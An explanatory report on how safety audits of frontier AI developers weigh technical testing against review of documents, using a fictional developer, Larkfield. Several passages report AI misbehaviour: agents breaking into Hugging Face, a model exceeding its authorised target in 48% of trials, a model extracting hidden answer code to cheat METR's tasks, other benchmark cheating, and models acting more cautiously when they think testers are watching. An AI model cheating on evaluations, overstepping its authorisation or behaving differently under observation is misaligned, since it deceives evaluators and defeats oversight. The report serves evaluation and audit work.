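# Weighting technical testing against documentary review in safety audits of frontier AI developers

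## What a frontier AI safety audit is and what it examines

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains or substantially extends general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. In a safety audit, an independent auditor uses non-public information to examine the company's systems and practices against stated criteria.

The auditor draws on two kinds of evidence, technical testing and documentary review. Technical testing means running a model, system or safeguard under set conditions and measuring what it does. Documentary review means examining policies, decision records, logs and written safety arguments, and interviewing staff where needed, either remotely or on the developer's premises. To produce a single grade, someone has to decide how much each kind of evidence counts, usually by giving each a weight, a number that multiplies its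 score before the scores are added together.

Safety audits overlap with model evaluations, management-system certification and government inspections. A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. Researchers typically give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The results describe the model, but not whether anyone at the company acted on them. NPR also counts assessments of a company's safety protocols as evaluations, so an "evaluator" in the press may be doing what this definition calls audit work. In management-system certification, a certifying body checks an organisation's procedures against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, and issues a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has an orderly process for managing risk, but only weak evidence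 of how dangerous any particular model is. Government inspectors act under public powers, whereas a private auditor has only the access that a contract or statute provides.

### Two kinds of evidence at one developer

Larkfield, a fictional developer, runs a misuse filter that screens users' requests and blocks those seeking help with weapons or hacking. The filter is a control, a measure a company takes to reduce a risk. Release checks and access restrictions are also controls. Under Larkfield's written policy, a release committee must see the filter's test results before each launch and may not approve a model if the filter blocks fewer than 95% of harmful requests.

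The auditor writes 400 harmful requests that Larkfield's engineers have never seen and sends them through the filter. The filter stops 372 of them, or 93%. She then spends two days at Larkfield's office. The policy is on file and up to date. The committee's minutes show that it approved the latest model on a Tuesday, but the server log shows that the test team didn't upload its results until that Thursday. Two committee members tell her that somebody read out a figure of 97% at the meeting. The engineer who produced that figure explains that it came from an older version of the filter.

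Testing would never have turned up the Tuesday meeting, and she could have read the minutes all week without learning about the 93%.

Her findings bear on three separate questions: does a policy exist, do people follow it, and does it work?

An auditor can establish whether a company has a policy almost entirely from documents, by asking for the policy and reading it. This is the easiest finding in the audit and the least informative, since a company can write a good policy quickly.

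Auditors mostly use records and interviews to check whether people follow the policy. Server logs generated automatically at the time deserve more trust than minutes typed afterwards by staff, because the logs are harder to sanitize. Testing can support this evidence. For example, the auditor can check that the filter now in use is the version the committee approved, or send a forbidden request from an ordinary customer account to see whether the filter is switched on.

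For a technical control, the auditor answers the third question, whether it works, mainly by testing. Larkfield's incident log helps a little, because it may contain kinds of real misuse that the 400 requests did not cover. But a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests still lets one in twenty through, and whether it works in the wider sense of keeping harm tolerable depends on what the model can do for the person who gets through and how often that person can retry. No single measurement is enough to decide this, so Larkfield has to argue from its test results to a conclusion about harm, and the auditor has to read and judge that argument. Controls made up of people pose a different problem, because she could test the committee only by staging a drill, for instance by handing it a failing result and watching what it does.

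The tests have their own weakness. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. The 93% figure therefore describes those 400 requests, and its accuracy as an estimate for anything else may vary.

Weighting testing against document review therefore largely means weighting whether technical controls work against whether the company has rules and keeps them. The drill and the safety argument do not fit this division neatly.

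### What the laws and pledges require

California's SB 813, the White House accord of September 2026 and the audit provisions of Illinois's new law do not set a ratio of testing to document review, but their wording favors one or the other.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster identifies the act's annual independent audits as the feature missing from both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Another firm, Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

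The audit duty is set out in Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, cited here in its engrossed form (the bill with a chamber's amendments written in). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the year before. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor examines compliance with Section 10, whose core requirement is that the developer write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

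The audit therefore clearly covers the first two questions, but it is less certain whether it covers the third. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations, so the auditor has to check that the developer arranged those assessments as it said it would. The section doesn't expressly require the auditor to run her own tests, and its access rules are written for document review. She gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require her to review the materials on its premises.

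Other parts of the Act suggest that an audit should involve more than documentary review. The audit firm must have experience of working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, a requirement that would be odd if auditors only read documents. The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. A separate clause, on when compliance with a federal rule can stand in for compliance with the Act, refers to audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which suggests that auditors should consider, at least to some extent, whether that assessment is sound. A mostly documentary audit would probably satisfy the text, but an auditor who considered access to the model "reasonably necessary" could make a credible case for it, and the first audits may well differ on this point.

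Outsiders should at least be able to see the difference, because each report must state the audit's methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

None of California's three relevant statutes mandates an audit. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's logic as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. Because SB 53 does not require a private audit, it sets no rules on how an audit should weigh technical testing against documentary review.

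SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant chooses the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use and submits them with its application. Developers do not have to hire a designated auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit under the Act's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

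Successive drafts of SB 813 shifted the focus of an audit from the AI system to the developer's internal controls. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records an earlier definition of a "covered audit" as an audit of the AI system or model itself. Under a draft that appears to be later, judging by the sequence of amendments in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the audit covered whether the system met minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements. In the final text, the auditor assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that the developer needs to comply with state law. This can still involve technical testing as well as document review, since Larkfield's filter is an internal control and assessing it means testing it. However, the final wording no longer explicitly requires a verdict on the model as a whole.

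The companion statute, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, and a registered auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the Act. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers registration, independence and misconduct, and mentions no required balance between technical testing and documentary review.

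NPR reports that the European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use third-party evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is also voluntary. Its safety and security chapter relies on both technical testing and documents. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories commit to running model evaluations, in many cases with outside evaluators, and to sending the EU's AI Office a written safety framework and a report on each model.

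President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and other early reports noted that it is voluntary. The signatories promise four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor, and a board committee. The outside assessor is to examine "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

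That phrase covers whether people follow the rules and, in the narrow sense, whether the controls work, but not whether the controls are enough. The accord sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and no single testing methodology, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories promise to work with an "auditor or evaluator", so one company could hire a firm that reads control records, another could hire a laboratory that attacks the model, and both would have kept their word. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar complaint about rigour and independence. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in tighter rules. But she also observes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills and that an assessment needs both, which fits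 the Larkfield case well.

The developers' pledges to embed evaluators go further on access. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access like an employee's. In mid-September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly, Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has expressed interest in a similar arrangement, NPR reports. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that welcomes the calls for embedding and sets five conditions:

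- Evaluators are independent of the developer and keep full editorial control.
- Developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only narrow and time-limited redactions, and can speak directly to the board.
- Developers do not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and funding continues after them.
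- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including systems, data, tools, physical spaces and private conversations with staff.

The letter explains what an audit should examine more clearly than the other texts do. Its signatories want evaluators to assess both the AI systems and the company's training, deployment, oversight, operational and safeguard practices, and they do not rank the two kinds of evidence.

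### How access and payment limit the evidence

When time is short, testing is the first part of an audit to suffer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the biological capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but then got only four days, as NPR found in SecureBio's own disclosure. According to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluation conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

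Money also limits testing, because tests use computing power that the developer usually owns. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, used about $400,000 worth of model access in its inquiry into a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI, and that OpenAI supplied it free. METR has disclosed that free computing and early access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It takes no other payment from them. The Illinois and California statutes address a cruder danger, fees that depend on an audit's results. A developer may pay its auditor, but Illinois forbids such fees, and California's SB 813 bars designated organisations from accepting them. Neither rule guarantees an auditor enough computing time to run the tests she thinks necessary.

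Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that the bargaining power would shift only if laws required third-party evaluation and specified how extensive it must be. NPR adds that no such laws exist, which is fair with respect to testing. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, but the requirement applies to no one before 2028 and sets no minimum amount of testing.

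Documentary review has different limits. An auditor under the Illinois rules may have to work from memory if the developer bans notes, and an evaluator without private access to staff would probably never have heard about Larkfield's 97%. A fixed weight does not account for these limits. If testing makes up 60% of the grade, it counts the same whether it lasted four days or twenty, unless the scheme separately grades the auditor's access and methods, as the proposed AI Assurance Levels do.

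## How technical tests are run and scored

Larkfield's 93% depends on more than its filter. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that any observed failure rate depends on the model, the method testers use to provoke failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and how they sample trials. Testers can get a different number from the same model by changing any of the other factors.

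### From a safety question to a number

Technical testing starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, and what help they would need from the AI system. For Larkfield, suppose it is a person with some laboratory training who wants to make a pathogen and keeps getting stuck. The auditor can then replace the untestable question of whether the system is dangerous with a test of whether it solves the problems at which such people usually get stuck.

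She then needs tasks that measure this ability and little else. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body that joins nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before running any tests and to inspect the test questions by hand where possible. Using existing question sets takes less work than writing new ones, but they can fail to measure the intended ability. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a biological weapons test that may only measure general knowledge of microbiology.

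The right version of the model to test also depends on the question. An auditor wants the safeguards off when measuring what the model can do, since refusals hide ability, but wants the version customers will use, with every safeguard on, when measuring what a customer can get from it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails.

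Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings and allow more reasoning time. The test understates the model's ability if they do too little of this. If they do too much of it on the same questions, the prompts end up working well only on those questions. The Network's guide therefore sets aside a handful of tasks for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. It lists tuning on the final set among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

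A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers run each task repeatedly, and the score depends on how they combine the runs. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt at every task, its average score is 20%, but its expected score is about 89% if testers credit a task when any of ten attempts succeeds. The average describes typical use, while the any-of-ten rule comes closer to what a patient attacker could achieve if they can tell when an answer works.

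Software can grade multiple-choice answers. For free-text answers, evaluators often use another language model with a written marking scheme, and they should check a sample of its marks against marks given by people.

The result needs an uncertainty interval. For 372 blocks in 400 requests, the Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95% range of about 90.1% to 95.1%. Larkfield's policy requires 95%, which is just inside that range. The filter fails if the requirement applies to the measured figure of 93%, but passes if a filter is rejected only when the whole range is below 95%. Larkfield should decide which rule applies before the test, and the auditor should be suspicious if Larkfield decides afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum considers results this close to a threshold the most worth replicating.

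Simple intervals can misstate uncertainty because some questions are much harder than others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty to analyze results for 22 language models on three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In many cases, this approach gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than the usual methods.

### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

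A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, so a high score on dangerous tasks indicates greater risk. A safeguard test measures how well a control stops misuse, so a high score is good. A propensity test measures the model's own tendencies, such as how often it lies or exceeds its instructions, so a low rate is good. Testers look for ordinary behaviour in a propensity test rather than peak performance, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

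OpenAI built a propensity test after the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time.

There is less written guidance for safeguard and propensity tests than for capability tests. The Network's guide covers neither. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has partly filled the gap for safeguards with *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan. Even for automated capability benchmarks, consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,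 a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute.

To put such different results on one scale, a scheme has to choose a worst and a best value for each test and measure where the result falls between them:

score = 100 × (result − worst) / (best − worst)

The formula also works for capability results, where a higher value is worse. Suppose Larkfield's model completes 30% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the worst value is 50% and the best is 10% (all the anchors here are invented), it scores 50. The filter's 93% scores 68 with a worst value of 80% and a best of 99%, but 33 if the scheme raises the worst value to 90%. Since the anchors change the scores, publishing the weights without them would leave out a good part of the weighting.

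Rare failures should be scored on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal credit for each tenfold reduction in the failure rate. On a plain percentage scale, a model that exceeds its instructions in 1% of trials would score 99 and one that does so in 0.01% would score 99.99, although the first misbehaves a hundred times as often. On a logarithmic scale where a 10% failure rate scores 0 and a 0.001% rate scores 100, the two models score 25 and 75.

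Capability results don't fit well in a common score, even after rescaling. In the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has to add safeguards and then test whether they are good enough, but crossing the threshold is not itself a failure. An auditor who awards points for weak capability would reward Larkfield for building a less able model and learn little about the company's controls. It may make more sense to use the capability result to set the anchors for the safeguard score, because the more a model can help an attacker, the fewer harmful requests its filter can be allowed to miss.

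### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose Larkfield revises its filter, the auditor sends 300 new harmful requests, each independent of the others, and the filter blocks them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

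Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, at least 95% of tests that long would turn up a failure. Dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Kaur credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

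| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in a million similar trials |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 1% figure is an upper bound on the filter's miss rate, so the true rate may be far lower. But a filter that misses one harmful request in 10,000 would pass the 300-request test 97% of the time and still let through about 100 of every million harmful requests.

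The bound holds only for trials similar to those in the test. The auditor sent only harmful requests, so her 1% bound applies to harmful requests, not to all uses of the product. If one use in a thousand is harmful, a million uses contain 1,000 harmful requests, and the bound allows up to ten failures. In a propensity test made of ordinary tasks, every use counts as a trial, so a 1% bound allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses.

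Interpreting Astra's 0% also requires the number of trials. No failures in 50 trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and no failures in 5,000 with a rate of up to about 0.06%.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor's 300 requests are 30 ideas with ten wordings each, she may have closer to 30 trials, and the bound rises to about 10%. If Larkfield's engineers know what kind of requests are coming, they can tune the filter to them. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers (2024)* notes that one may have to assume developers have already calibrated a system to pass such a test. Real attackers also keep trying new approaches after release. The model may also treat testers differently from customers. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports research in which models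 gave somewhat more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI lab's employees.

A test can be too small to reveal rare harmful answers even when its requests come from the same population as real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. They estimate the probability that each test request produces a harmful answer, rather than recording one answer as safe or unsafe. They then extrapolate from the requests with the highest probabilities to the worst ones likely to appear in a much larger sample. When they used 900 requests to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their tests of the worst single request, the method's estimate was too low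 34% of the time. The method is useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a pass mark, and the forecasts assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution.

Running more trials becomes impractical for very rare harms. Kaur considers an auditor who wants to tell a model with a given failure rate from one that fails half as often. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a run with no failures on the 520 prompts of the public benchmark AdvBench only slightly lowers the odds that the model is the worse one, multiplying them by 0.77. Even 100,000 trials with no failures cannot halve those odds if the higher rate is below about 14 in a million. Kaur concludes that certification for harms that rare would have to rely on other evidence.

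That evidence could come from documents or from a better test. If an attack campaign broke unsafe models nine times in ten and safe ones once in ten, one failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the rates above. Kaur picked these figures to illustrate the arithmetic. To get figures she could rely on, an auditor would have to try the campaign on models she already knew to be safe or unsafe. She would need both kinds, because a campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence about which kind a model is, however high its success rate.

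### How scoring choices move the result

Several disputes in 2026 show how much a score can change even when the model stays the same. They concern capability benchmarks, so they are evidence about the reliability of scores, not the safety of the models.

Test scores depend partly on the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games scored against human play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% under the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The model's best score rose to 99.9% under an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the adapter.

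OpenAI had already seen this with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when similar features were turned on, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so 38.3% is closer to the average human score than it looks.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the more flattering setup, but ARC Prize reports both and treats them as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. An auditor comparing Larkfield with a competitor needs identical conditions. If she wants to know what a determined misuser could achieve, she needs the strongest harness that person could plausibly build. The two kinds of score are easy to mix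 up. A widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, a standard-harness score, and TNW concedes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same.

Grading rules can matter even more. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the human completion time of tasks that the model can finish half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

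- If they count as failures, METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours).
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours).
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably.

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. It still judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This conclusion therefore rested on expert judgement and partly on the developer's own numbers. The range can be wide even without a dispute over cheating. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

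Cheating can be less disruptive than this. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's past test records in 2025 and found that models had cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of them on each of two public benchmarks. The figure was at least 4.8% on an internal hacking benchmark, because the automatic grader gave models credit for crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

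The tasks can also be faulty. SWE-bench Pro asks models to make changes to real software projects and grades the changes with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some prompts are vague or misleading, so good work is marked wrong. Other tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. The first two faults lower the score and the third raises it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the public set, so if the 30% estimate is right, they must have passed some of the broken tasks.

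OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro only because an older version, SWE-bench Verified, also had problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set of 500. OpenAI also found that models had been trained on test material, a problem known as contamination. Every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks.

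Answers can also leak during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. NIST staff also discovered that agents had found an answer in a configuration file they could access.

The best protection is to write new tasks, as Larkfield's auditor did, keep them private, and block internet access when a task doesn't need it. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see in advance, although PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that it will start with models that process images and text.

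### What software can do and where experts are needed

Once an auditor has set the tasks and rules, software can run thousands of trials, log every step, grade tasks that have a definite answer and calculate the confidence interval. It can also scan transcripts for refusals or signs of cheating. NIST found that AI reviewers did this best when staff gave them concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore. It expects evaluators to keep combining such tools with manual inspection.

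The SWE-bench Pro audit gives a rough idea of how much a mostly automated check misses. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, while experienced software engineers identified 249. The gap was widest for tests that checked too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers may have been too strict in places, but tests that check too little let bad work pass, so this would be a particularly serious fault to miss in a safety test.

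Experts are hardest to replace in designing tests and interpreting the results. In design, a biology expert has to judge which laboratory problems would hold an attacker back, and a hacking expert has to judge whether a simulated break-in resembles a real one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading can push evaluators to test what a machine can mark at the expense of what they wanted to know. In interpretation, experts have to decide whether cheating counts, where the threshold belongs and whether a result near it is good enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses a safety case, a structured written argument, to connect safeguard results to a deployment decision. The auditor needs the developer's documents to judge that argument.

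## How governance documents are reviewed and scored

Larkfield's auditor begins the documentary half of her work by requesting the safety framework, every version of the release policy, the committee's minutes, the test reports behind each launch, the incident tickets, and the server logs that would confirm the dates on these records. She notes how long each item takes to arrive, from the same afternoon to three weeks, and whether she had to send a reminder.

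The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describe how to audit one control, the secure development of models. Auditors interview the people who run the control, read the policies, obtain a full list of the models that the company built or changed during the audit period, and inspect the records for a sample of those models.

The auditor checks that each policy names an accountable person, that somebody approved it, and that the company reviews it at least once a year. She also marks each sentence that she could later prove false. She would mark "The committee must see the results before each launch", because she can compare the date the committee saw the results with the launch date, but not "We take safety seriously", which is too vague to check.

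The list of models needs a separate check, because Larkfield could leave out an embarrassing release or forget one. The Alliance has auditors compare the list with training logs and deployment pipelines. If customers are using a model that isn't on the list, the omission counts as a finding even before the auditor opens any files.

The auditor then examines a sample of the records. Suppose Larkfield made 40 release decisions last year and the committee approved four of them before the test results arrived. A random sample of ten decisions would miss all four about 30% of the time, and a sample of twenty would miss them about 5% of the time. With only 40 decisions, she may as well read them all, but a developer makes thousands of code changes, so she has to sample those.

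The Alliance puts interviews first, so the auditor learns how people think the process runs before she reads how it is supposed to run. A second round at the end also makes sense, because by then she has specific dates to ask about. In the last step, she compares each written promise with the matching record. Larkfield's Tuesday approval and Thursday upload could be innocent if the test team had emailed the results on Monday, so she asks for the email before she writes anything down.

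### Design, implementation and operation

Auditors separate a control's design from its implementation and its operation over time, and the evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

| | What the auditor asks | Evidence she needs | Larkfield's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Would it reduce the risk if it ran as described? | Policy, threat model, specification, reasons for any threshold | The 95% rule and Larkfield's reasons for choosing 95% |
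| Implementation | Is it in place now? | Live configuration, code, access rights, one case followed from start to finish | The filter version that customers' requests pass through today |
| Operation | Did it keep working throughout the period? | Dated records from many months, monitoring data, repeated tests | Minutes and logs for all 40 releases, and block rates month by month |

A screenshot of the filter's settings proves that the filter was on when the screenshot was taken, but not that it was on in March. If Larkfield introduced the release check last week, there is no operating record to examine, so the correct entry is "not yet known" rather than a pass or a zero.

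The Alliance's steps for input validation (screening requests for attacks) run roughly as follows. The auditor checks that the documented process covers the known threats and that the mechanisms exist. She then checks that the developer regularly stages attacks on its own model, fixes what it finds and tracks how well the screening performs. Although these steps use many testing terms, an auditor could complete most of them by reading the developer's test reports, without sending the model any hostile requests.

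### What a visit adds

An auditor who works remotely reads what the company sends her. On site, she can also ask for related files she was not shown, watch an engineer run a log query, and talk to employees whom management did not select. Under the Illinois act, she may have to visit to see some material, because the developer can require her to read it on its premises.

Much of this depends on the auditor's access, and little of it requires her to be on site. She could watch the same query on a shared screen during a private call. Remote work also gives her more time with the files and lets her pass them to a specialist, if the developer allows copies. Observing a release meeting may not show her normal practice, because staff are likely to run it more carefully when an auditor attends. The best reasons to visit are to choose records herself and to ask questions that staff haven't had time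 to prepare for.

### Turning a document into a number

Reviewers need a rubric to score a document, meaning a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria for developers' frameworks, each graded from A to F. One criterion, credibility, is how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. They suggested that grades could come from a survey of outside researchers, from a panel that grades, discusses its reasons and then revises, or from an auditor with access to confidential information and key staff. They did not weight the criteria, although they doubted that all were equally important.

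In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (revised 2026) used a much more detailed method to score twelve companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

The scale has seven levels from 0 to 100%. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one with important gaps. The top levels are 75%, 90% and 100%, where 100% means treatment to the highest possible standard. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than loose ones ("we may consider").

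The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Anthropic's overall score is therefore

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%

Within each dimension, the researchers set weights by their own judgement of importance. A criterion's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the groups that contain it. For example, a commitment to external auditors makes up half of the audit group, which is a fifth of governance, and governance is a quarter of the total, so the commitment counts for 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5%. Coverage of the main risks in the literature counts for 5%. Proof that safeguards on a released model are good enough counts for 1.75%, about a third as much, although a developer can earn those marks through a strong outside verification process instead.

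| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
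| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring provision for every criterion from its rivals would score 54%, so the demanding standard only partly explains the low scores. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All twelve scored zero for stating the risk they would accept as a numerical probability multiplied by a numerical severity.

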